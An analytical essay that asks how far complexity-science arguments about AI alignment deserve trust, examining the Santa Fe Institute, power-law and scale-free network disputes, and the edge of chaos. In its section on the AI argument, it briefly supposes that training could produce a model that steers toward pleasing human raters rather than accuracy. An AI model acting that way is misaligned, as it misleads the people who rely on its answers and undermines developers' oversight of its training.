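# How much weight to give arguments from complexity science about AI alignment

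## Complexity science and its argument about AI goals

Complexity science is the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to infer from the parts alone. Economies, ant colonies, immune systems and brains are the standard examples. Researchers look for patterns common to these systems. They rely heavily on computer simulation because equations describing many interacting parts rarely have simple solutions.

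Some writers on artificial intelligence use ideas from complexity science to argue that nobody can foresee what advanced AI systems will end up pursuing. Some of them conclude that alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, will probably fail. The weight these arguments deserve depends partly on the track record of complexity science.

### Where the field came from

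*Complex Systems Science* (2012), a study of the field's literature, traces complexity science to operational research, game theory and cybernetics, which developed around the first computers after the Second World War. Its best-known home is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. According to John German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own history, the chemist George Cowan began in 1982 to gather senior colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory for weekly talks about problems that fell between university departments. The group incorporated in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute because a local treatment centre already had the name Santa Fe Institute. Cowan later bought the name. That autumn, about 60 guests attended two founding workshops and heard a plan for a centre without departments, where social scientists would borrow methods from physicists, biologists and computer scientists.

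Many of those who took up the work were physicists, and their training shaped it. Cosma Shalizi, a statistical physicist who spent five years at Santa Fe as a student and postdoc, outlines this history in *The Genealogy of Complexity* (2021), which he drafted in 2003. Statistical physics derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its atoms. In the 1960s and 1970s physicists developed renormalization, a way of averaging over small-scale detail step by step to see which features survive. They found that very different materials follow the same laws near a phase transition, such as the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. A crude model could therefore give accurate numbers for a real substance. The physicist Per Bak summed this up as "details don't matter", a phrase Shalizi heard him use more than once.

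Chaos theory attracted younger physicists with almost the opposite lesson, that a tiny detail can matter enormously. Cheap computing let them simulate whatever they liked. Shalizi's outline also gives the less flattering explanation that statistical physics was running out of problems that were both interesting and solvable, while each professor kept training several successors. These physicists had not learned statistics, because their discipline leaves data analysis to other specialists, and this was a serious gap for people about to make claims about data from biology and finance.

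### Why nobody agrees on a definition

Practitioners admit in *Challenges in Complex Systems Science* (2012) that they have no agreed definition of "complex". In *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995), the science journalist John Horgan reported that the physicist Seth Lloyd had once listed at least 31 definitions. The obvious one, many parts with nonlinear interactions (effects out of proportion to their causes), is far too broad. *What Isn't Complexity?* (2015) dismisses it as vacuous because it covers everything from a salt crystal to a zebra. Another definition measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Random text has no short description, so by this measure, as Horgan points out, the output of typing monkeys is more complex than *Finnegans Wake*. According to *Complexity* (2011), some people go further and think a science of complexity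 can never exist, because every phenomenon has some complexity to describe.

David Krakauer, the Santa Fe Institute's president, defines the field much more narrowly. In a 2023 interview, Mindscape's *David Krakauer on Complexity, Agency, and Information*, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that it studies "teleonomic matter", meaning matter with a purpose. On this view, all complex systems carry an internal encoding of the world they live in. A microbe's genome, a brain and a computer all do this, but a ball rolling down a hill does not, and neither does a galaxy or a hurricane, however intricate.

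Carroll had expected hurricanes to count as complex systems, and many physicists would agree. They see complexity science as physics applied to new subjects and unified by its methods, which are the mathematics of networks, phase transitions, information and chaos. For them, it doesn't matter whether the object under study has a purpose. The choice between these definitions affects what anyone can infer about AI. A model that stores information about the world clearly fits Krakauer's definition, but that definition doesn't imply that the model is unpredictable. On the physicists' view, the model is another collection of interacting parts, and someone still has to show that a given method works on it.

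### Four terms

A **power law** is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, uses the populations of American cities as an example. If $p(x)$ is the relative frequency of cities with population $x$, then over a wide range

$$p(x) = Cx^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Taking logarithms gives $\ln p(x) = -\alpha \ln x + c$, which is the equation of a straight line, so a power law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. If $\alpha$ were 2, a city of two million people would be a quarter as likely as a city of one million.

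City sizes also have a **heavy tail**, meaning that very large values are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Human height has no such tail. The tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. Newman compares this with the populations of New York (8 million in the 2000 census) and Duffield, Virginia (52), a ratio of about 150,000. Power laws are only one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, so a heavy tail by itself does not establish a power law.

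**Chaos** is behaviour under fixed rules in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, it grows about a billionfold in thirty steps. *Prediction* (2010) gives the physical example of the air in an office, which contains roughly $10^{25}$ molecules. The path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

**Emergence** has a looser meaning, which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) try to define precisely in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They require, at minimum, a coarser and shorter description of a system that still predicts what it will do. For example, a physicist can use fluid dynamics to predict how water flows from a few bulk quantities, without knowing the position and momentum of every molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden, although AI researchers often use the word for abilities that appear abruptly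 as models grow.

### The quarrel over the field's worth

Horgan complained in 1995 that the Santa Fe Institute had promised a unified theory and had not produced one. John Holland, a computer scientist there, had spoken of general principles governing economies, embryos, immune systems and computer networks. Several insiders were already sceptical. Melanie Mitchell, Holland's former student, said of a unified theory, "I don't even know what that would mean." Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found the institute, criticised colleagues who noticed that a simulation looked like some biological phenomenon and immediately treated it as a model of that phenomenon.

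Horgan thought complexity science rested on a bad inference. Simple rules can generate complicated patterns on a computer, but it does not follow that simple rules generate the complicated patterns in the world. The same mistake appears in Shalizi's outline, in the habit of taking a power law as proof of one favoured mechanism when, as Newman notes, many mechanisms produce power laws.

Nearly thirty years later, the verdict had hardly changed. Horgan (2024) wrote in *The Chaoplexity Delusion* that researchers on chaos and complexity had found no new fundamental laws of nature, but granted that their ideas are tools that work well in some contexts and badly in others. That is a large concession, because a field can be useful without unifying science. Shalizi's 2003 list of successes is short but real: methods for analysing data without a model, and work on things that are toy models to begin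 with, such as artificial neural networks. In 2021, Shalizi added the study of networks.

Complexity science has no unified theory, so showing that AI training is a complex system does not by itself support any conclusion about AI. If there were a proven law of all complex systems, showing this would be enough to apply the law to AI training. Without such a law, claims about AI need evidence from AI specifically.

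AI safety researchers have had a similar dispute. In a December 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called complex-systems thinking "usually a trap". Habryka had several times put a lot of effort into Santa Fe papers and come away thinking they had little substance. The more general worry was that fields advance when they share a way of settling questions, such as an experiment or a proof, and interdisciplinary work often starts without one.

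The other speaker in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* was Nora Ammann (2023), who co-founded a programme that brings researchers on biological and social systems into AI safety. Ammann conceded that there is "bad or kinda hollow work" under the label and declined to defend the field as a whole. But Ammann thought the better work shares methods borrowed from physics, network science and the theory of dynamical systems, so researchers can correct its errors in the usual way. Ammann also thought this work was better at showing how an agent's surroundings shape its behaviour, which researchers miss when they hold the environment fixed and credit everything to the agent. Both speakers could be right, because Habryka was judging the typical paper and Ammann the good ones. Finding out how often the methods work would require checking whether particular claims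 held up.

A later LessWrong post, *On Complexity Science*, includes a joke that is directly relevant to AI. An imaginary spokesperson for the field admits to making sweeping claims from toy simulations, but says not to worry because the claims usually take the form "and therefore X is hard to predict".

### The argument about AI

In the argument about AI, X is the set of goals that a model acquires in training. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, nobody programs a modern AI model with hand-written instructions. Developers start with a neural network, which is a set of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model, for instance, predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights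 slightly to reduce any error. Post-training refines the model with further examples, or with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. A goal here means whatever a system's behaviour consistently steers toward, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write the goal into the weights. If human raters reward a model's answers, training might produce a model that steers toward accuracy or one that steers toward pleasing raters, and both would earn the same rewards whenever the accurate answer is also the one that pleases raters.

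The argument is that training is a complex process, so nobody can predict which goals it will produce, and those goals will therefore probably not be the ones the developers intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of the argument. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes them calling a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict".

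Both steps need more support than the word "complex" provides. If a complex system is defined as one whose behaviour is hard to infer, then calling training complex already assumes much of what the first step is meant to prove. The second step needs a premise about probabilities. A lottery ticket is likely to lose because many other tickets have the same chance of winning, not because the draw is unpredictable. Unlike in a lottery, developers choose training examples and rewards to make the outcomes they want more likely, so the argument has to show that this influence is too weak or favours the wrong outcomes.

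The phrase "cannot predict" is also ambiguous. People tend to conflate three claims: that a system is complicated, that nobody can predict its details, and that nobody can predict anything useful about it. A computer chip has billions of transistors and adds two numbers correctly every time, so a complicated system can still be predictable in detail. Nobody can predict the motion of every air molecule in an office, but an engineer can predict quite accurately what the temperature will be an hour after someone turns on the heating.

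In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the gap between the second claim and the third on cellular automata. They used rows of black or white cells in which every cell updates by a fixed rule, based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, had conjectured that most of the complex-looking automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find a later state than to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, threw away some of the information in each block, and searched for a new rule that would correctly govern the blocks. They found one for 240 of the 256 original rules.

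Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if an observer groups the cells into blocks of three and marks a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black patches simply shrink from their edges.

This is good evidence that unpredictable detail can coexist with predictable larger features, but weaker evidence that the predictable features will be the ones anybody cares about. The method also worked on Rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is provably irreducible, but one of the resulting predictions was only that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld also limited their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, and a neural network is a different kind of system. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems such as fluids, in which near-identical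 parts follow simple laws, from systems that learn, in which adaptation changes each part individually and the structure comes from a complicated environment. Language models are systems that learn, so the physicists' experience that small details stop mattering at larger scales may not apply to them.

For AI training, the first two claims are easy to accept. A large model is complicated, and no developer could forecast its individual weights. The argument about goals needs something closer to the third claim, and it is unclear whether a model's goals are more like the temperature of the room or the path of one molecule. Developers could also manage without a full forecast, since it would help just to know that one training method makes a dangerous goal much more likely than another does.

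## Power laws in networks

The best-documented dispute over a general claim in complexity science is about networks. A network is a set of nodes joined by links, such as web pages joined by hyperlinks, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. In the late 1990s, a group of physicists claimed that degrees follow a power law in most large networks, whatever they are made of. They called such networks scale-free because a power law has no typical value. In such a network, if nodes with 20 links are a fifth as common as nodes with 10, then nodes with 2,000 links are a fifth as common as nodes with 1,000.

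The claim was precise enough to test, and people drew practical conclusions from it, so its history is a fair check on how far to trust general statements about complex systems, including those about AI.

### Preferential attachment

In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert reported power laws in four networks. The exponent was 2.3 for 212,250 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and 2.1 for links to pages in a sample of the World Wide Web. It was 3 for citations between scientific papers and about 4 for the power grid of the western United States. They wrote that the pattern held "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents".

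Existing models did not produce this pattern. In the standard random network, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, so most nodes have close to the average number of links, and highly connected nodes (hubs) practically never occur. Barabási and Albert thought this model left out that real networks grow and that new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Because of this second tendency, called preferential attachment, a new web page is more likely to link to a famous page than to an obscure one.

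Their model begins with a few nodes. At each step a new node arrives and makes $m$ links to existing nodes, choosing node $i$ with a probability proportional to its degree $k_i$:

$$\Pi(k_i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}.$$

After $t$ steps the network has about $mt$ links. Each link has two ends, so the degrees add up to about $2mt$, and node $i$ gains links at the rate

$$\frac{dk_i}{dt} = m\,\frac{k_i}{2mt} = \frac{k_i}{2t}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k_i(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{1/2},$$

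where $t_i$ is the step at which the node joined. A node that joined at step 100 has ten times as many links by step 10,000 as it started with, while a node that joined at step 2,500 has only twice as many.

The power law follows from this head start. A node has more than $k$ links only if it joined before step $m^2t/k^2$. Nodes join at a steady rate, so the fraction with more than $k$ links is about $m^2/k^2$, and the fraction with exactly $k$ links is approximately

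$$P(k) = \frac{2m^2}{k^3}.$$

The exponent is 3 whatever the value of $m$.

Barabási and Albert then removed each ingredient in turn. When new nodes were linked to existing ones at random, very large degrees became exponentially rare. When the network did not grow, a power law appeared at first, but links kept accumulating until every node was linked to every other. They concluded that a lasting power law needs both growth and preference.

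The model did not match the data closely, since the exponents of the four real networks ranged from 2.1 to 4. Barabási and Albert showed that small changes to the rules could shift the exponent. They also found in simulations that the power law appeared only when preference was exactly proportional to degree, a demanding condition that film producers and web authors need not meet.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

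Many researchers identified power laws by plotting degrees on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) quotes the network scientist Petter Holme recalling how he squinted at the screen from an angle to judge whether a curve was straight.

Data can look roughly straight on logarithmic axes without following a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed this in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. They drew 100 numbers each from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal distribution. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, and it can have a heavy tail without following a power law. All three samples looked roughly straight.

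A straight line fitted by computer can still give the wrong exponent. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and fitted a straight line to the histogram on logarithmic axes. The slope gave an exponent of 1.5 with a stated error of only 0.1, so a researcher who did not know the true exponent would have had no warning that the estimate was wrong.

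### How to fit a power law

Clauset and colleagues proposed a method that starts by choosing a threshold, because real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum value, if at all. The researcher fits a power law to the data above each possible threshold, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve, and chooses the threshold with the smallest gap. A threshold that is too low includes data that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high discards usable data.

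The exponent comes from maximum likelihood, which means picking the value that makes the observed data most probable. For $n$ values $x_i$ at or above a threshold $x_{\min}$, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}, \qquad \sigma \approx \frac{\hat\alpha - 1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose five nodes have degrees 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40, and the threshold is 10. The natural logarithms of the ratios of degree to threshold are 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.69 and 1.39, which add up to 2.67. The estimated exponent is therefore $1 + 5/2.67 = 2.87$, and its standard error is $1.87/\sqrt{5} = 0.84$. The range within one standard error is about 2.0 to 3.7, so we cannot tell from these data whether the true exponent is above or below 3.

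This formula treats degrees as continuous quantities. For whole numbers, Clauset and colleagues recommend subtracting 0.5 from the threshold inside the logarithm, which changes the estimate to 2.71 and the error to 0.76, so the exponent could still lie on either side of 3. Clauset and colleagues also advise caution with fewer than about 50 data points, but even 50 is not enough here. Because the error shrinks with the square root of $n$, it would take about 900 nodes above the threshold to place an estimate of 2.87 two standard errors below 3.

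Fitting a power law to any set of numbers yields an exponent, so the next step is to check whether a power law fits at all. The researcher generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and counts how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs. If the share is 10% or less, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. Small samples pass easily whatever distribution they come from, so passing does not prove that the data follow a power law.

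The last step is to compare the power law with a rival such as the log-normal, using the same data above the same threshold. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$\mathcal{R} = \ln L_{\text{power law}} - \ln L_{\text{log-normal}},$$

where $L$ is the probability of the data under each fitted curve. A positive value favours the power law and a negative value favours the log-normal, provided that $\mathcal{R}$ is too far from zero to be a fluke.

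Clauset and colleagues applied the method to 24 data sets that others had said followed power laws. They could rule out a pure power law in seven of them, including the number of links to web sites, the kind of data that had started the excitement about networks. In the other 17, a power law was plausible, but usually so was at least one other distribution. They could reject the log-normal in only one of the 24 data sets, and they judged the support for a power law "good" in only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

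The method can reject data simulated from a true power law, as Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) point out in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*. A failed test therefore counts against the power law, but not conclusively.

### Why an exponent of 3 matters

An exponent of 3 is the boundary between two kinds of network. The average of the squared degrees is proportional to

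$$\sum_k k^2 \cdot k^{-\alpha} = \sum_k k^{2-\alpha},$$

which is finite if $\alpha$ is above 3 and grows without limit otherwise. In any real network the average is finite because the network is. But if the exponent is below 3, the average keeps rising as the network grows, because the largest hubs increasingly dominate it.

Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, considers very large networks that have a finite average degree and are otherwise wired at random. If the average squared degree is infinite, even a barely infectious disease can persist in such a network, and a large linked cluster survives the random removal of any fixed fraction of nodes below 100%. The average squared degree is infinite when the power-law exponent is below 3, so an estimate on the wrong side of 3 would lead to the wrong conclusion on both points.

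### A test on nearly 1,000 data sets

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied these methods to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, social life and other fields. Many data sets contained more than one list of degrees. A citation network, for example, has one for the citations papers receive and another for the references they make. Broido and Clauset graded each data set by how many of its lists met increasingly strict conditions. An earlier preprint, Broido and Clauset (2018), covered 927 data sets and had slightly different results.

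| Grade | Condition | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scale free | Neither super-weak nor weakest | 43% | 49% |
| Super-weak | No rival curve fits better, in at least half the lists | 52% | 46% |
| Weakest | Power law not rejected, in at least half the lists | 33% | 29% |
| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes above the threshold | 24% | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and super-weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half the lists | 11% | 10% |
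| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of lists, super-weak in at least 95% | 4% | 4% |

The grades overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The preprint's abstract described the 52% as having the "weakest-possible evidence", but this figure is for the super-weak grade, which allows the power law to fit badly as long as the rivals fit no better. Only 29% of the published data sets passed the basic plausibility test.

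The log-normal again did well, fitting better than the power law in 48% of the data sets and worse in 12%. The comparison was inconclusive in the rest. Results also varied by field, with 28% of technological networks but no social networks reaching the strong grade.

The choice of data sets mattered little for the strongest grade but a lot for the looser ones. Fungal networks made up 28% of the collection, and all of them failed. They grow across physical space, so there was no reason to expect them to be scale-free. Leaving them out raised the share of networks meeting the strongest grade only from 4% to 5%, but the share meeting the weakest grade rose from 29% to 40%, and the share meeting the super-weak grade from 46% to 65%.

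### The replies

Barabási answered the preprint in March 2018 with a commentary, *Love is All You Need*. He argued that a pure power law appears only in idealized models, because real networks also lose nodes, gain links between old nodes and contain some nodes that are more attractive than others, all of which change the distribution of links in predictable ways. He compared fitting a pure power law to every network to dropping a feather and concluding that the theory of gravity is wrong.

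Clauset told Quanta Magazine that someone who watched 1,000 falling objects would soon see how gravity and air resistance work, whereas studying nearly 1,000 networks had revealed nothing so clear. The mathematician Steven Strogatz added that gravity is the dominant effect on most falling objects, while networks do not seem to have a single dominant effect. This is a good answer to the analogy, because corrections can rescue a theory only if someone works out beforehand what they should be for each network.

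Barabási had a stronger point about the grading. A citation network could fail because of its list of reference counts, which nobody had claimed to be scale-free. According to passages Barabási quoted from the preprint's appendix, none of the simulated networks grown by preferential attachment reached the top grade. The published paper includes a more lenient version in which a single suitable list is enough, and simulated directed networks grown by preferential attachment then reach the top grade. The original grading was too harsh, but even under the lenient version only 18% of the real data sets reach the top grade.

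Other researchers changed the definition. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, count a distribution as a power law if

$$P(k) = \ell(k)\,k^{-\gamma},$$

where $\ell(k)$ is any function that changes very slowly at large degrees, such as a logarithm. (Their full definition is slightly broader still.) This is reasonable, since the preferential attachment model itself produces a power law only in the tail. Using this definition on 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each, they classed 49% of the undirected ones as power-law.

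The broader definition concerns only what happens as degrees become infinitely large, so a distribution can take any shape up to a fixed degree, however high, and still qualify. Voitalov and colleagues say that no statistical test can settle whether a finite set of degrees comes from such a distribution. They also accept exponents up to 5, a cutoff they call arbitrary. They would therefore count a network with an exponent of 4 as power-law, even though it would have none of the special properties of networks with exponents below 3.

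A more testable defence relies on the size of the network. No hub can have more links than there are other nodes to link to, so the tail of even a truly scale-free network drops away at the end. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), by a team including Banavar and Caldarelli, looked for the pattern this should leave and found it in many real networks.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-freeness under node removal*, explain how such a test works. The researcher draws random samples containing a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the nodes, and plots the degrees for each sample and for the whole network. If the network is scale-free, a suitable rescaling makes all four curves coincide. Jeong and colleagues tried this on simulated networks grown by preferential attachment. After they removed a fifth of the nodes at random, the mismatch between the curves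 was 1.25, below the limit of 3. When they removed the same number but favoured hubs, the mismatch was 18.2, even though the degrees still resembled those of a scale-free network more than those of a random one. Because a network can fail this test, passing it is evidence that the network is scale-free.

Holme (2019) suggests in *Rare and everywhere* that better terminology could end the controversy. It would certainly help, because "scale-free" has meant a pure power law, a power law in the tail, a heavy tail of any kind, and a network built by preferential attachment. But the early claim was specific, and the network scientist Duncan Watts complained to Quanta Magazine that researchers had never retracted it and had let its meaning shift until it fitted all the evidence.

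### Fitting rules that disagree

In November 2026, Wang returned to the same collection of data and examined 3,440 lists of degrees with two fitting rules. Broido and Clauset's rule treats degrees as whole numbers and keeps all nodes of equal degree together. The other rule treats degrees as continuous and can place the cut in the middle of a group of nodes with equal degree. In 10.6% of the lists, the two rules put the exponent on opposite sides of 3. (Wang's paper gives the boundary as 2 because it uses the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which is lower by one.)

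Seemingly minor details can change the answer. With the continuous rule, moving the cut within a single group of tied nodes was enough to cross the boundary in 9.9% of the lists. In a network of physicists who had coauthored papers, the estimated exponent was about 7 when the computer could choose any threshold and about 4 when Wang limited the range.

Wang proved that, in networks grown by preferential attachment, the continuous rule's bias shrinks no faster than the random error. The estimate approaches the right answer as the network grows, but the usual confidence interval remains off-centre.

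The two rules agreed about the boundary in almost nine lists out of ten, so exponents are not meaningless. But this is only mildly reassuring, because both rules assume a power-law tail and could both be wrong.

### Would the Internet fail if its hubs were attacked?

In July 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási argued in *Nature* that scale-free networks survive random failures but break apart when an attacker removes the hubs. The journal described this vulnerability on its cover as the "Achilles' heel of the internet". According to Quanta Magazine, internet experts have roundly disputed that description.

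The Internet is one of the better examples of a scale-free network, at least when mapped as autonomous systems, which are networks each run by a single organisation such as an Internet provider. Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of 2.12, with an error of 0.09, and found a power law plausible, although a power law that falls off faster at the largest degrees fitted better. Wang's figure for another such map is equivalent to 2.10. If the prediction fails for the Internet, a badly fitting power law is not the main reason.

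You can't tell much about how a network is wired from the number of links each node has. John Doyle and colleagues argued this about the Internet in 2005, and Walter Willinger, David Alderson and Doyle developed the argument in 2009. A router can handle only so much traffic, so engineers can give it many slow connections or a few fast ones. Routers with the most connections therefore tend to sit near the edge of the network, where they serve large numbers of homes and offices. The backbone consists of routers with fewer but much faster links, and engineers build in alternative routes. Destroying a hub at the edge cuts off its customers but doesn't affect most other traffic.

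Each hub on the map of autonomous systems is an organisation's entire network, often with equipment in many cities, so an attacker cannot delete it the way a simulation deletes a node.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási were right about their simulated networks, but they wrongly assumed that the Internet would behave the same way because its links were similarly distributed. Engineers had arranged the Internet's links for a purpose. An argument about AI could be wrong for the same reason if it applies a general property of complex systems to a system that developers have deliberately shaped.

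### Do epidemics on networks have no threshold?

In simple models of an epidemic, a disease dies out unless its infectiousness exceeds a threshold. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which infection passes along each link, divided by the rate at which people recover. If people can catch the disease again and the network is otherwise random, a standard approximation puts the threshold at

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k^2 \rangle},$$

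where $\langle k \rangle$ is the average degree and $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is the average squared degree. The square appears because a person with many contacts is both more likely to catch the disease and able to pass it to more people. With an exponent between 2 and 3, $\langle k^2 \rangle$ grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold falls towards zero.

A real network is finite and therefore has a threshold, but the threshold can be very low. The Internet map that Clauset and colleagues used has an average degree of 5.63 and a standard deviation of 37.83, so the formula gives a threshold of about 0.004 for something like a computer virus. For a random network with the same average degree, it gives about 0.15. The hubs lower the threshold by a factor of about 40, and the calculation doesn't assume that degrees follow a power law. Barabási points out in his reply to the preprint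 that a large variance is enough to produce the effects that made scale-free networks interesting.

Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for locating an epidemic threshold even when real degrees are only heavy-tailed. They are more sceptical about results that need the variance to keep growing with network size. For 3,662 lists of degrees, they calculated the ratio of the average squared degree to the average degree. If most networks had exponents between 2 and 3, this ratio should have risen steeply with size. They found no such general trend, and networks with hundreds of nodes often had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger.

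The claim that epidemics have no threshold holds for an infinite mathematical network. Its useful lesson is that highly connected people make an epidemic easier to start, though even that depends on the network. Human diseases spread through social contact, and Broido and Clauset found no strong examples of scale-free structure among social networks.

### One law and one mechanism

Heavy tails are common in networks, and that part of the original claim has held up. Clauset and colleagues ruled out the thin-tailed exponential distribution in 21 of their 24 data sets, several of which were networks. Barabási compared nine well-known networks with random ones and found more variation than expected in all but the power grid, "which is not scale-free". The power grid had been one of the four examples in 1999. Heavy tails are not universal, however, since the exponential fit better than the power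 law in 41% of Broido and Clauset's data sets and worse in only 33%.

The idea of a single mechanism has held up less well. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) shows that preferential attachment can come from a rule that doesn't take popularity into account. Suppose a new node picks an existing node at random and then links to one of its neighbours. A node with 100 links is the neighbour of 100 others, so new nodes will reach it far more often than a node with two. Someone who follows references from one paper to the next would produce this effect without knowing which papers were famous. Vazquez finds different local rules behind different networks, including the copying of existing nodes in protein networks.

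Growth is also unnecessary. In *Emergent scale-free networks*, Lynn, Holmes and Palmer (2024) start with an arbitrary network of fixed size, detach links from random nodes, and reattach them partly at random and partly with a preference for well-connected nodes. The network becomes scale-free. Barabási and Albert's version without growth had failed to produce a scale-free network because it only added links.

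These results support Newman's point that a power law does not identify its cause. Altmann (2024) argues in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* that disputes like this one persist mainly because researchers disagree about methods, models and what a law is supposed to mean, and only secondarily because of new data. Better curve-fitting alone would not have settled which mechanism was responsible.

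Records of how a network grew can help show whether preferential attachment shaped it. Preferential attachment predicts that nodes with more links will tend to gain new ones faster, and anyone who knows when each link appeared can check this. Broido and Clauset consider the evidence for preferential attachment strong in scientific citation networks, where every paper has a date.

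## The edge of chaos

Complexity scientists have also made the general claim that systems compute or adapt best at the boundary between order and chaos. As Horgan summarised the reasoning in 1995, a crystal is too orderly for anything new to emerge in it and a turbulent fluid is too formless, so truly complex things, such as amoebae and bond traders, must lie in between. The physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase "the edge of chaos" for this boundary in 1988. Researchers have since looked for it in cellular automata, genes, brains and artificial neural networks, with very uneven results.

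### Langton's parameter

Christopher Langton, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, looked for the boundary in cellular automata. An automaton's rule is a table with one entry for each possible pattern of a cell and its neighbours, giving the cell's next state. Langton chose one state as "quiescent" and defined lambda ($\lambda$) as the share of entries that lead to any other state. If cells are black or white and white is quiescent, $\lambda$ is the share of entries that produce a black cell.

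Langton sampled many rules at each value of $\lambda$, as Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) recount in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*. At low values, the typical automaton soon froze. As $\lambda$ rose, typical behaviour changed to repeating patterns, then to long-lived, intricate ones, and finally to apparent randomness. Langton thought automata capable of complex computation would most likely lie near the critical value where order gives way to chaos. Computation needs memory and communication, and he expected to find the two together over long times and distances only near that value. Automata with two colours have two critical values, one on each side of 0.5, because swapping the colours turns a rule with a low $\lambda$ into one with a high $\lambda$.

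However, $\lambda$ describes the average rule, and individual rules can be nothing like the average. Here are two of the 256 rules with eight entries, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

| Cell with its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state under rule 204 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Next state under rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

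Under rule 204 every cell keeps its current state, so nothing ever changes. Rule 30 is chaotic. It violates Langton's additional requirement that a cell keep its state when its neighbours share that state, but rule 150 meets this requirement, has a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and is also chaotic.

Langton had warned that $\lambda$ predicts behaviour well only when the set of possible rules is large, so these examples do not refute the claim. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that behaviour also varied widely among larger rules with the same $\lambda$, and that Langton's averages showed no sharp transition. The evidence for a sharp transition, at a $\lambda$ of about 0.27, came from automata with infinitely many states and some randomness.

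### Packard's experiment and the attempt to repeat it

Packard tested whether evolution would lead to the critical values. In these automata a cell's next state depended on seven cells (itself and three on each side), so each rule had $2^7 = 128$ entries. The task was to turn the whole row black if most cells started black, and white otherwise. This is hard for an automaton because each cell responds only to its neighbourhood, while the answer depends on the entire row.

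Packard used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It scored a population of random rules on many starting rows, removed the worst, and replaced them with mutated recombinations of the rest. Packard located the critical regions, at $\lambda$ values of about 0.25 and 0.80, by measuring how fast a small difference spread through the row at each value. After 100 generations, the rules had gathered near 0.23 and 0.83. Packard took this as evidence that evolution favours the edge of chaos when a task requires complex computation.

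Mitchell and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 rules per run, spread evenly over all values of $\lambda$. In each generation they tested every rule on 300 new rows of 149 cells, half with a black majority and half with a white one. A rule's score was the average share of cells that ended in the right colour. The best 50 rules survived unchanged, and 50 new ones replaced the others. After 30 runs of 100 generations, the rules had gathered near 0.43 and 0.57. Five of the 3,000 rules were in the critical regions, which had held about two-thirds of Packard's rules.

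Good rules stay near 0.5 because the task treats black and white symmetrically. If a rule has a $\lambda$ well below 0.5, most of its entries produce white cells, so it will reduce the number of black cells on some rows with a slight black majority. White may then become the majority, and the row will wrongly end up white. A rule with a high $\lambda$ makes the opposite mistake. The best rule known, which three mathematicians had designed for another purpose, has a $\lambda$ of exactly 0.5 and scored about 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

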